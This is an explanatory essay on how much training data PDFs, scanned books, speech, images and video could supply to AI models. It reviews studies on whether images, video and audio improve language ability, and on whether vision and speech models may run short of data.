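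Hugging Face built its FinePDFs dataset from 1.29 billion distinct files. A small classifier sent 369 million of them, mostly scans, to a vision-language model and the rest to software that needs less computing power. So over 70 percent of the files already contained digital text that was usable without image recognition. This text had gone unused mainly because it was awkward to extract. Removing duplicates, spam and failed files then cut the collection by about two thirds. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025) gives the final total as 475 million documents in 1,733 languages, which works out to about 6,300 tokens per document.

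Printed books are a smaller source so far. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) processed the books that Google had scanned for Harvard's library since 2006. The 394 million pages contain 248 billion tokens when split by GPT-4o's tokenizer, and up to 311 billion when split by others. The scanned volumes average about 247,000 tokens and 392 pages. The published average of 231,000 tokens is lower because it includes about 71,000 catalogue entries without any scans. At least 60 percent of the volumes date from 1820 to 1920, so the collection has a lot of Victorian prose but very little on modern subjects such as computing.

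AI companies scan books too. *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue's essay on the shortage of training data, mentions a book-scanning project at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as an example of a dataset created from scratch. At Harvard's average, a million books would yield about a quarter of a trillion tokens, so a developer would need about 74 million books to reach even the low estimate for YouTube's speech.

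| Source | Amount of material | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos that OpenAI reportedly transcribed | 1 million hours | 7.5 to 12 billion |
| Harvard's scanned books | 394 million pages | 248 billion |
| All indexed podcasts | 97 million hours | 0.7 to 1.2 trillion |
| FinePDFs, after filtering | 475 million documents | 3 trillion |
| All of YouTube, if it were continuous speech | 2.45 billion hours | 18 to 29 trillion |
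| Indexed web | – | 500 trillion |

An hour of speech contains about as much text as 12 to 19 pages of a book in Harvard's collection. The million hours from YouTube therefore contain about as much text as 30,000 to 49,000 of these books, and Harvard's full collection contains 20 to 33 times as much. Extracting the text from all of Harvard's scans again would cost about $75,000 at the rate Poznanski and colleagues report, and the 160 processors running DeepSeek-OCR could do it in 12 days.

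FinePDFs has already been filtered, so its size can't be compared directly with the unfiltered estimate for YouTube. Hugging Face kept about a third of its PDFs, while the filtering for FineWeb kept only about 15 percent of the original tokens. At those rates, YouTube's 18 to 29 trillion tokens would shrink to between 3 and 10 trillion, and removing the time when nobody is speaking would reduce the total further. All the speech on YouTube might therefore provide roughly one to three times as many tokens as FinePDFs.

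There could be far more PDFs elsewhere. Poznanski and colleagues cite an industry source for the claim that people have created trillions of them. Even one trillion, at 6,300 tokens each, would contain 6.3 quadrillion tokens, more than 12 times as many as the indexed web. But the great majority are presumably documents like invoices, bank statements and forms, which are private and nearly identical to one another, so this total is a poor guide to the amount of useful text.

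### Describing what nobody said aloud

Transcription misses anything in a video that nobody says aloud, such as how a potter's hands move or what a gauge reads. A vision-language model can describe these things in text. The process is the same as for reading a page, except that the developer trains the model on captioned pictures and asks it to describe what a picture shows. For video, the model might receive a few frames from each scene and describe what changes between them.

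Diagrams are a promising source of new text because they often contain facts that appear nowhere in the surrounding text. Wei and colleagues trained DeepSeek-OCR to convert pictures of charts into tables, using 10 million charts, which they generated by computer so that they would know the numbers behind each one. They also trained it in a similar way on 5 million drawings of chemical structures.

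Descriptions of images and video could supply an almost unlimited amount of text. Describing each of 10 trillion images in 100 tokens would produce 1,000 trillion tokens, twice the indexed web. Describing every ten seconds of YouTube at the same length would add 88 trillion, at least three times the maximum for speech. A large company could afford the computation. A model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion operations per token, so reading a 1,000-token image and writing 100 tokens about it takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP. Ten trillion images would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around three times the training compute of Llama 4 Behemoth.

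The number of tokens in these descriptions is a poor guide to how much a language model could learn from them. The developer can double the number by asking for descriptions twice as long, and the extra words may contain nothing new. Descriptions of near-identical photographs would also be nearly the same. A description also depends on what the describing model has already learned, largely from existing text. If the model doesn't recognize a rare tool or an unusual way of tying a knot, it will probably leave out the detail that was worth recording.

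Sometimes the model makes up the description. Hugging Face found that its text recognition model had written three fluent paragraphs for a page that was blank except for some decorative handwriting. They described a network of lines that supposedly stood for social and economic relationships. The model was supposed to copy text, so this isn't a fair test of captioning. But a language model trained on a trillion tokens of invented text like this would learn very little about the world.

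### Whether the extracted text is worth having

The best argument for extraction is that some of the text is unusually good. Hugging Face trained models with 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens each from different collections. Models trained on FinePDFs did about as well as those trained on a strong selection of web pages, and a mixture of the two beat Nemotron-CC v2, which the team regarded as the best existing dataset. A smaller selection of the most educational PDFs did better still. But these results measure quality per token. Each run used far less text than was available, so the experiment can't show how much 3 trillion extra tokens would help a developer who had already used the whole web.

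Careful extraction also helps, though the measured gain is modest and depends heavily on one test. Poznanski and colleagues took a partly trained model and continued its training on 50 billion tokens of academic papers, once with text from an older extraction program and once with olmOCR's version of the same papers. The model averaged 53.9 across six tests with the older text and 55.2 with olmOCR's. They attribute most of the gain to two tests, one of science questions and one of reading comprehension, but according to their own scores about 70 percent of it came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The score on MMLU, a broad exam, didn't change.

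The argument for transcribing speech is mostly that it contains knowledge missing from written text. Much practical knowledge never gets written down, and some of it comes up when a mechanic explains a repair on camera or two engineers talk on a podcast. willdepue's essay argues that this kind of knowledge, including undocumented ways of working, is what the web lacks most. But it places most of that knowledge inside organizations and people's heads, where no recording exists either. OpenAI's reported decision to transcribe a million hours of recordings suggests that the company expected some benefit, but a published comparison of models trained with and without transcripts would be stronger evidence.

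Some of the extracted text would duplicate text that already exists, though how much is hard to estimate. Epoch AI points out that many recordings of speech, such as audiobooks, already exist in written form, while most podcasts do not. The 680,000 hours of audio used to train Whisper all had transcripts online, but these come to only 5 to 8 billion tokens, so existing transcripts of that quality probably cover a very small part of all speech. The overlap in content may be larger, since a video that summarizes a Wikipedia article adds new sentences but hardly any new facts.

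Google had apparently already trained on some of the PDFs that Poznanski and colleagues wanted to label, though the evidence is slight. When they were choosing a model for the labeling in October 2024, they rejected Google's Gemini because it often returned an error instead of the text. The error meant that the output was too similar to Gemini's training data. By February 2025 the error was rare, perhaps because Google had changed the check.

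Recognition errors are often hard to detect. Whisper's decoder and the models that read pages predict likely text, so when the sound or image is unclear they tend to produce text that reads well but is wrong, which is harder to filter out than garbled characters. Early versions of Whisper added speakers' names, nearly always incorrectly, because many training transcripts included names. Poznanski and colleagues found that models shown only the image of a page would finish incomplete sentences and sometimes invent longer passages. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-OCR wrongly answered a question about contempt of court although the document contained the answer, and attributes the error to the model relying on what is probable instead of what is on the page. This is weak evidence, because it is a single example and DeepSeek-OCR is not mainly meant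 for answering questions.

Hugging Face estimates that invented text like that on the nearly blank page affected about 0.1 percent of pages. The team could search for these passages because they always started with the word "The", and a second model then checked the suspicious pages. Invented text without such a pattern would have stayed in the dataset, so 0.1 percent is better read as a minimum. The true rate may still be tolerable, given how many false statements the web contains.

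For speech, errors also limit which recordings are worth using. A TED talk transcript with 4 percent of the words wrong is probably fine for training, while a meeting transcript with 36 percent wrong may do more harm than good. Languages with little written text online would benefit most from new transcripts, but speech recognition is also least accurate in those languages. Radford and colleagues found that halving the error rate in a language takes 16 times as much transcribed training audio.

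Even a perfect transcript omits the speaker's tone and timing and everything in the picture. Sarcasm can look like sincere praise on paper, and a long pause before an answer disappears. In a repair video, "turn this one until it clicks" is useless to a reader who can't see which part the speaker means. Developers who want a model to learn from this missing information have to train it directly on the sound and images.

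## Does training on images, video and audio make a model better at language?

Training directly on images and audio would keep information that transcripts lose, and there is plenty of material, perhaps 194 trillion tokens on YouTube alone. How useful that supply is for language depends on how much a token of video improves a language model compared with a token of text. If they were equally useful, YouTube would be equivalent to a large new supply of text, though smaller than the web's. If video added nothing to a model's language ability, training on all 194 trillion tokens would use computing power without making the model any better at language.

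### How researchers measure transfer

Training a model on one kind of data or task can improve its performance on another, an effect called transfer. Transfer can also be negative, meaning the training makes performance worse, which researchers call interference or competition.

The usual test is to train one model on text alone and a second on the same text plus another medium, such as video, then compare how well they predict text that neither has seen. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.2, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Researchers can also compare the two models' scores on text-only exams.

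This comparison is easy to get wrong. Most images in training datasets come with captions, so a model could improve from the captions alone. The second model also trains on more tokens, which takes more compute. And some experiments fix the total number of tokens instead of the amount of text, so every image token displaces a text token. These experiments test whether images can replace text, which is harder than helping when added to it.

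The scaling law from the first section shows roughly how large an effect to look for. For a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text, another 520 billion would lower the loss by about 0.024, or the perplexity by about 2.4 percent. The same number of video tokens should have the same effect if they are as useful as text tokens.

### Two readings of Plato's cave

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Modeling* that text is "a lossy compression of reality" that leaves out much of the world's physics, geometry and causes, and that good text is running out. They compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall and take them for the real world. They want models to learn from the visual world itself.

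One of the paper's senior authors is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who has made the case for years with a comparison to a small child. In LeCun's 2024 version, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A text dataset of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, has 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as a large language model, and nearly all of the child's data came without words.

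The comparison has the same weakness as counting video tokens, since much of what reaches the eye repeats from one second to the next. YouTube also has about 150,000 times as many hours of video as the child has had waking hours, so if children learn so much from so little, the shortage seems to be of good learning methods, not footage. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, which makes it hard to argue that language depends on sight. In *Position*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) make the more modest and more plausible claim that video holds important information about the physical world that is difficult to put into words.

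The roboticist Sergey Levine used the same allegory in *Learning and Control* in June 2025 to explain "why language models succeeded where video models failed". Models that predict the next word became generally capable and models that predict the next frame did not, even though video is abundant and shows the world directly. Levine's explanation is that text records what people think, as well as what the world looks like. To predict the next line of a proof or an argument, a model has to imitate some of the reasoning that produced it, whereas predicting the next frame of a street scene requires knowing how cars move. Much video may also be redundant for a language model, because people have already written down that cars stop at red lights and that glasses break when they fall.

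The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. LeCun's suggests that training on pictures helps a model with space, movement and physical objects, while Levine's suggests that it does little for mathematics, law or most of what is on the web. Both could be right, and the experiments mostly suggest that they are.

### Competition and synergy

The first large study of how different kinds of data interact was Meta's *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, computer code and chemical formulas. To fit their scaling laws, they trained models with 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens. They first studied each kind of data alone and then seven pairs, with half the tokens from each kind in the pair.

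For a pair of datasets, they fitted this formula:

L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^a + B/(D₁ + D₂)^b

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models, each trained on one kind of data. C is the most the mixed model can gain from what the two kinds have in common. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the two kinds, which the model has to learn with the same parameters. As in the ordinary scaling law, these terms shrink as the model and datasets grow. When C is larger than their sum, the mixed model's loss is lower than the average of L₁ and L₂, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call synergy.

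The formula implies that two kinds of data may compete in a small model but help each other in a larger one. For speech and text, it predicted that this competition would disappear at 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a model of that size, and it clearly outperformed the corresponding models trained on speech or text alone.

That is encouraging for adding audio to text, but the formula averages the two losses, so a lower average could come mostly from better speech prediction. The model was also very short of data, with 1.5 tokens per parameter instead of the compute-optimal 20, so almost any extra data may have helped it.

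### Adding video and captioned images to text

The experiments in *Beyond Language Modeling*, from March 2026, are much larger. Tong and colleagues trained models from scratch with 2.3 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active for any one token. The baseline used 520 billion tokens of web text. Each of the other models used the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of raw video, captioned images, or a mixture of video, captioned images and navigation recordings. They sampled video at one frame per second.

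On web text, the model trained with video had slightly lower perplexity than the text-only model. The model trained on the mixture had slightly higher perplexity than the text-only model, and the one trained with captioned images had the highest. On a second collection of text, which was less like the training data, all three did a little worse than the text-only model.

Half a trillion tokens of video did almost no harm to the model's language ability, which favors LeCun's side. But 520 billion extra tokens of text should lower perplexity by about 2.4 percent, while Tong and colleagues describe the video result as matching the baseline. A token of video therefore improved language ability far less than a token of text would have, and possibly not at all.

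Captioned images were worse for language than video without any words, which seems odd. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions are responsible, because they are written in a different style from ordinary web pages and pull the model's predictions away from that style. They measured how much three sets of captions differed from the web text, and perplexity was worse with the sets that differed more. The explanation is plausible, though three sets are not much evidence.

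Captions also complicate the results of *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), but in the opposite direction. In this July study, researchers from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion tokens of text and as many as 75 billion tokens of captioned images and documents that mix text with pictures. The models learned to predict only the words.

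With the same amount of text, average scores on 16 text benchmarks barely changed. The researchers estimated that a mixed model would need 4.7 percent more compute than a text-only one to reach the same text loss when the added data equalled 10 percent of the text, 9.8 percent more at 20 percent, and 16.9 percent more at 30 percent.

These figures measure the extra compute needed, but they also suggest a small gain. Suppose a text-only model reaches a certain loss with 100 units of compute. A model with 30 percent added data needs 116.9 units to reach the same loss, about 90 for the text and 27 for the added data. Training on the added data therefore saved about 10 units of training on text. These numbers come from fitted curves and assume that the developer can also choose the best model size, but taken at face value they suggest some positive transfer. We can't tell from them whether it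 came from the pictures or from the words around them.

### Removing the pictures

In October, the same group tested this directly in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained each of the six model sizes twice, each time with 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion of image-and-text data. One model in each pair received the real images. For the other, they replaced every image token with the same blank filler and left the captions, the order of the data and all the training settings unchanged. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from the content of the images.

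There was hardly any difference on ordinary text. The loss gap at equal compute ranged from −0.095 to +0.128 percent and averaged −0.006 percent, and the two fitted scaling curves nearly overlapped. Average scores on 15 language benchmarks were also close. If the pictures had no effect on text loss here, the saving in the July study probably came from the accompanying words rather than the pictures.

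As expected, the real images did help the model predict captions, and this benefit grew with compute. Training with real images also improved the largest model's results on text-only tests of spatial reasoning, such as following a described route or planning how to stack blocks. It scored 44.25 percent with real images and 39.87 percent with blanks. In Blocksworld, where a model must give a complete and valid list of moves to rearrange a pile of blocks, the scores were 27.6 and 21.0 percent.

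This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something from pictures and use it in text. It fits the July study, in which adding image data improved answers to text-only questions about mazes and maps. The images had little effect on the two smallest models, but the effect grew with model size. The gains are also in the areas we would expect if LeCun is right. Averaged over the largest model's training, images added 5.2 points in planning, 3.0 in navigation and 2.9 in locating objects. In the other three categories, which include geometry and everyday physical knowledge, the average gap was less than 0.6 points.

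The overall gap did not grow steadily with model size. It was 3.62 points in the model with 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 points in two larger ones, and zero or negative at one of the six sizes. Some of this variation must be chance, because there was only one pair of models per size. Most of the skill also came from text. With blanks in place of images, the largest model still improved from 20.81 to 39.87 percent as its training data grew from 25 to 325 billion tokens.

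### Text helps vision more than vision helps text

Transfer from language to images is easier to find. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), an August study from Meta, held image data at 50 billion tokens and added between 12.5 and 200 billion tokens of text. More text improved image generation and raised scores on every group of image-understanding tests. When the study held text at 50 billion tokens and added captioned images for the model to describe, language scores fell slightly. Adding images for the model to generate made no clear difference to language.

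Tong and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry in March. In one of their tests, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of ordinary text answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. This may be partly because people use words both to ask questions about pictures and to describe the pictures they want a model to generate, so a model that is better at language has an advantage in both tasks.

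In the August study, the researchers also paired 50 billion tokens of text with 50 billion tokens of images of varying complexity. Images of a single solid colour lowered the text perplexity by 0.211, and images of random noise lowered it by 0.183. Video raised it by 0.052 and ordinary photographs by 0.075. A solid-colour image can't teach a model English, so the improvement must come from some side effect on training. Similarly, text made of repeated single letters improved image generation more than real web text did. A small improvement in loss is therefore weak evidence of transfer, because the model may have learned nothing from the added data.

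This disagrees with the March video result, in which raw video lowered perplexity slightly. Both effects are tiny. Perplexities in the August study's main comparison were between 15 and 20, so a rise of 0.052 is about 0.3 percent. The two experiments also used different clips and amounts of data. The design of the network seems to matter more. In a test with very simple text and images, a model that used the same parameters for both had a perplexity 0.272 higher than a text-only model. When the researchers gave text and images separate feed-forward layers, which hold much of a network's capacity, the perplexity was 0.211 lower than the text-only model's.

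For a developer who is short of text, the most useful numbers in the August study may be those from runs with a fixed total of one trillion tokens:

| Text tokens | Image tokens | Text perplexity | Average language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 billion | 100 billion | 15.48 | 48.1% |
| 500 billion | 500 billion | 15.98 | 46.6% |
| 300 billion | 700 billion | 16.73 | 45.0% |
| 100 billion | 900 billion | 19.27 | 41.9% |

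Images are a poor replacement for text here. Replacing 800 billion of the 900 billion text tokens with image tokens raised perplexity by 24 percent. The scaling law from the first section predicts a rise of about 12 percent from the missing text alone. That law describes other models and data, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the added image tokens made up for any of the missing text.

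### An estimate of how much text the images cancel

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, reached a harsher verdict on images in October. They ran 268 experiments with text, images and audio, using up to 150 billion tokens and models of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters. All were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The researchers extended the usual scaling law by replacing the number of text tokens with an effective number:

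effective text = text × e^(v × h)

Here h is the share of the other kind of data in the mixture, and v measures transfer. A positive v means the other data acts like extra text, and a negative v means it cancels some of the text. The estimated v for images is −0.558. With one trillion tokens of text and 100 billion tokens of images, h is about 0.09, and the images cancel the benefit of roughly 50 billion tokens of text.

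This result is closer to the near-zero effects in the other studies than it seems. With 520 billion tokens each of text and images, the same v implies that the images cancel out about a quarter of the text. Because returns to data diminish, losing that much text would raise perplexity by only a little over 1 percent.

Differences in the training task could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Khandelwal and colleagues' models had to predict image tokens as well as words, which takes up capacity, while those in *More Than Seeing* only had to predict words. Khandelwal and colleagues also found that text helped their models understand images but interfered with generating them, whereas in the August study text helped with both. The two studies used different encoders, and Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their coefficients probably depend on the choice of encoder.

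### Speech

The evidence is thinner for audio than for images, even though speech ought to be the easiest case because it is already language. Khandelwal and colleagues trained models on audio alone, on audio with text, and on all three kinds of data together. The audio-only models improved predictably with more data and more parameters, as text models do. In the mixtures, the estimated effect of audio on text was slightly positive (v = 0.146). But when the researchers repeated the fit, leaving out one model size each time, v averaged 0.099 with a standard deviation of 0.37. They concluded that audio has no reliable effect on text in either direction.

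The experiment could hardly have found one. The encoder produces 40 tokens per second of audio, but a second of speech contains only about 2 to 3 text tokens. The largest amount of audio in a run was 25 billion tokens, or about 174,000 hours. If all of it had been continuous speech, it would have contained 1.3 to 2.1 billion text tokens. Most of these runs had 75 to 100 billion tokens of text, so even a model that learned as efficiently from spoken words as from written ones would have gained the equivalent of only 1 to 3 percent more text. That corresponds to a v of roughly 0.1, which is close to the estimate and far smaller than the estimate's uncertainty.

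The result shows that language models learn words inefficiently from speech, not that they learn nothing from it. A model has to process 12 to 19 times as many tokens for audio as for a transcript of the same words. Any benefit from the extra tokens would have to come from tone, timing and emphasis, which no text benchmark in these studies tests.

Aghajanyan and colleagues' 2023 speech-and-text model remains the main positive result. Their formula predicts that competition between types of data harms smaller models more, and their model had 30 billion parameters, so their result is compatible with the newer one. Khandelwal and colleagues also found that training a model on other data as well as text leaves less capacity for text, though the reduction is smaller than for images or audio.

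### Pages of text as pictures

Training on images has clearly improved language ability more than training on text in one case, where the images were pictures of text. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) continued training four existing Qwen and Llama models on a collection of scientific PDFs. One version of each model trained on the text software had extracted from the PDFs, about 80 billion tokens. The other trained on images of the same pages, about 20 billion tokens after the researchers removed the blank areas. Both versions also trained on about 100 billion tokens of other text.

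An encoder turns each small patch of the page into a list of numbers. Without copying out the words, the model learns to predict the next patch from the ones before it, much as it would predict the next word.

For all four models, the version trained on page images scored higher on text-only exams than the version trained on extracted text, after identical fine-tuning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one Qwen model scored 79.3 percent with page images and 76.2 percent with extracted text. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, page images raised scores by 0.4 to 2.1 points over extracted text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to figures, equations, tables and page layouts, which text-extraction software often garbles or drops. Consistent with this, the advantage was largest on test material with a lot of visual structure and disappeared on mostly plain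 text.

Part of the GPQA difference in that Qwen model arises because training on extracted text lowered the score, which was 77.8 percent before the extra training. The method still looks promising enough that training for the scientific model described in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) includes it as a stage alongside ordinary text. Developers may therefore do better to train on the pages of scanned and digital documents as well as on the words that software extracts from them.

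This finding can't safely be extended to video in general. A page from a physics paper is full of written language and diagrams drawn to explain something, so in Levine's terms it is a record of thinking. The models had also learned to read long before they saw these pages. Zhang and colleagues say they don't know whether the method would work with natural images or video.

### A model that has already read everything

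None of these experiments reproduces a text shortage, in which a developer would add video to a model already trained on nearly all the available public text. The effective stock of public text is around 300 trillion tokens. The largest runs from scratch, in the August study, trained models of 13.5 billion parameters on two trillion tokens in total. That is less than 1 percent of the stock, and more text would have helped those models a good deal. Even Qwen3, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained further, had been trained on only 36 trillion tokens, or about 12 percent of the stock.

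At that point, loss on ordinary text would be a poor measure of whether video helps. By the scaling law, doubling a dataset of 300 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.002, so even video that was exactly as useful as text could barely lower it. Anything video could still add would be things that people rarely write down, which a test on ordinary web text hardly measures. The block-stacking and navigation tests, where images helped, come closer to measuring them.

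Mixing modalities probably works better in larger models. In the formulas of both Aghajanyan and colleagues and Khandelwal and colleagues, competition for a model's parameters does less harm as the model grows. But Khandelwal and colleagues' formula also has a data term, in which images cancel out part of the text. That term depends on the mixture and does not shrink as the model grows.

Researchers have tested video only lightly. Tong and colleagues used only one small frame per second, and Khandelwal and colleagues left long video for later work. The companies behind the leading models now commonly train them on text, images and audio together. Some have presumably made these comparisons at full scale, but they keep the details of their training secret.

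## Will image, video and speech models run short of their own kind of data?

Even if video does little to improve language models, developers need it to build models that recognize, generate and predict images and sound. These models face no general shortage of data yet. The largest documented collection amounts to about 4 percent of the hours on YouTube, and most are far smaller. A shortage could still develop if developers train video models at the scale of today's largest language models and keep discarding most of the footage they collect. Some special kinds of recording are already scarce.

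### The 2022 forecast for images

Villalobos and colleagues forecast in 2022 that image datasets would grow as large as the stock of images sometime between 2030 and 2060. They used the same method as for text.

They estimated the stock in two ways. One estimate started from the 3.2 billion pictures that people shared each day in 2015 on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook. They extrapolated this to between 5 and 20 billion a day, then divided by 5 to 15 because people share the same picture several times. They also counted each second of YouTube video as one image, assuming that 10 to 50 percent of the footage was usable. This gave a stock of 9.5 trillion images. The other estimate, based on figures from a market research firm, was 1.3 trillion. Combining the two gave a median of 4.4 trillion, growing by about 8 percent a year. (The paper prints a range of 8.1 to 23 trillion around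 this median, which can't be right. The lower limit was probably meant to be 0.81 trillion.)

The largest image dataset in 2022 had 3 billion images, and dataset size was projected to grow by 18 to 31 percent a year. Based on past growth, the largest dataset would be as large as the total stock of images in 2046, with a 90 percent interval from 2037 to 2063. Based on expected compute, this would happen in 2039, with an interval from 2032 to 2050.

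The 2046 date is hard to reproduce. A dataset of 3 billion images growing 31 percent a year would take 27 years, until about 2050, to reach the stock of 4.4 trillion, even if that stock never grew. Villalobos and colleagues probably gave some weight to a few unusually large recent datasets, which they mention as a possible sign of faster growth.

Growth has been faster than 31 percent a year in at least one case. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind dataset of 100 billion images with accompanying text. This is 33 times the size of the 2022 record, reached in a little over two years. Growth of 31 percent a year would have produced fewer than 6 billion images in that time. If datasets grew at that rate from 100 billion images, they would reach 4.4 trillion in 2039.

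But Google built that dataset to find out whether training on that many images helps, and other developers have chosen to train on far fewer. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learns from images without any text. The model's main training dataset has 1.7 billion images, selected from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts. For *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA kept 767 million of 7.8 billion images.

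The estimate of supply has held up better. Epoch AI's later figure of roughly 10 trillion images is within the plausible range, and Villalobos and colleagues called their image estimates lower bounds in their summary of the forecast. They didn't adjust for quality because they didn't know how to tell a good training image from a bad one. Meta and NVIDIA each kept about a tenth of their images. A tenth of 4.4 trillion images is 440 billion, which is still about 260 times as many as Meta selected.

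### The largest documented collections

NVIDIA has published some of the largest figures for video data. Its Cosmos models simulate the physical world so that developers can train robots and self-driving cars in simulation. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reported that the first version started from 20 million hours of raw footage. Ten months later, *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reported 35 million hours for the successor, Cosmos-Predict2.5.

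*Emu3.5* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model trained on 63 million videos averaging 6.5 minutes, or about 6.9 million hours. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta used over 1 million hours of video to train a model that fills in hidden parts of a clip.

Speech collections have grown faster. OpenAI trained the first Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio in 2022. A year later, it trained the third version of its largest Whisper model on 1 million hours with existing transcripts and 4 million transcribed by the previous version. In 2025, Alibaba trained the audio encoder of Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes in text, images, audio and video, on 20 million hours. The same year, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reported training its speech model MiMo-Audio on more than 100 million hours.

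The table compares the hours of recordings with YouTube's 2.45 billion hours, and the number of images with a stock of 10 trillion. YouTube is only a reference point, since the recordings come from many places.

| Model or dataset | Year | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's image-and-text dataset | 2025 | 100 billion images | 1% |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | 1.7 billion images, selected | 0.02% |
| Cosmos 3, images | 2026 | 767 million images, selected | 0.01% |
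| V-JEPA 2 | 2025 | over 1 million hours of video | 0.04% |
| Emu3.5 | 2025 | 6.9 million hours of video | 0.3% |
| Cosmos, first version | 2025 | 20 million hours of video, raw | 0.8% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 2025 | 35 million hours of video, raw | 1.4% |
| Whisper | 2022 | 680,000 hours of audio | 0.03% |
| Whisper, third large version | 2023 | 5 million hours of audio | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2025 | 20 million hours of audio | 0.8% |
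| MiMo-Audio | 2025 | over 100 million hours of audio | 4% |

The table omits Cosmos 3's video because NVIDIA gives only the number of raw source videos, 3 billion. That is about a tenth of the 29 billion on YouTube. If the source videos matched YouTube's average length, they would total about 250 million hours, but they could easily be much shorter.

Google may have used more video than any of these. Daoud Jackson, an analyst at Omdia, says that YouTube's content "forms the backbone of Google's video training data for Gemini", according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Google has not published the number of hours, so the documented collections are best treated as a minimum.

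If a collection of 20 million hours doubled every year, it would pass YouTube's present total after seven years:

20 million × 2⁷ = 2.56 billion hours

Counting from the first Cosmos model, that would be early 2032. NVIDIA's own growth from 20 to 35 million hours in ten months is close to a doubling per year, which gives the assumption some support, though two data points are a weak basis for a trend. With growth of 50 percent a year, it would take 12 years, and if the hours tripled every year, it would take less than four and a half. YouTube is growing too, and if its hours grow by 10 percent a year, it would take eight years of yearly doubling instead of seven.

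Audio collections could match YouTube's total hours sooner. The largest has 100 million hours and would get there in less than five years if it doubled every year. Audio training data grew about 150-fold in the three years between the first Whisper and MiMo-Audio, or more than fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest collection would match YouTube in about two years. Developers would struggle to keep that up, if only because much of YouTube contains no speech.

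The number of tokens a model can be trained on is also a limit, along with the hours of video available. In its first training stage, Emu3.5 samples an average of 0.27 frames per second and uses up to 1,024 tokens for each frame, so a second of video takes up to 276 tokens. At that rate, all of YouTube would come to as many as 2.4 quadrillion tokens, more than 180 times the 13 trillion that Emu3.5 was trained on.

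### Vision needs more data as models grow

A very large video model might need most of that footage. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong and colleagues measured how the optimal amount of training data grows with the compute budget, for text and for images. They trained models of different sizes at several fixed compute budgets, found the size with the lowest error at each budget, and fitted a curve to the results.

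For dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the best number of parameters N and training tokens D grew with compute C as follows:

Text: N grows as C^0.47 and D as C^0.53

Images: N grows as C^0.37 and D as C^0.63

The result for text is close to the square-root rule from the Chinchilla paper. With a hundred times more compute, the optimal amount of training data grows about 11-fold for text and 18-fold for images. For images, a larger share of extra compute should therefore go into data, and a smaller share into model size, than for text.

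That difference becomes large when one model has to handle both text and images, because the data needs of both must be compared at the same model size. For a model with N parameters, the best amount of text grows as N^1.13 (0.53/0.47) and the best amount of image data as N^1.70 (0.63/0.37), so the ratio of image data to text grows as N^0.57. Compared with a model of 1 billion parameters, the relative need for image data is 14 times as great at 100 billion parameters and 51 times as great at 1 trillion. A developer would then have to train on too little image data or far too much text.

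The exponents describe growth but don't fix a starting point, so we can suppose, for illustration, that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens of text and 20 billion of images or video. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters would then need about 50 trillion tokens of text and 2.5 quadrillion of images or video. Tong and colleagues use 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second, and at that rate all of YouTube comes to about 2.3 quadrillion tokens. The model would therefore need slightly more visual data than all of YouTube contains before any filtering. Training it would take about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 300 times the compute used to train Llama 4 Behemoth.

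That number is very uncertain. The largest budget for which Tong and colleagues report results is 10²¹ FLOP, more than ten million times smaller, and extrapolating that far turns a slight error in an exponent into a large error in the estimate. They also measured the error on still images with captions, so the exponents for video may differ.

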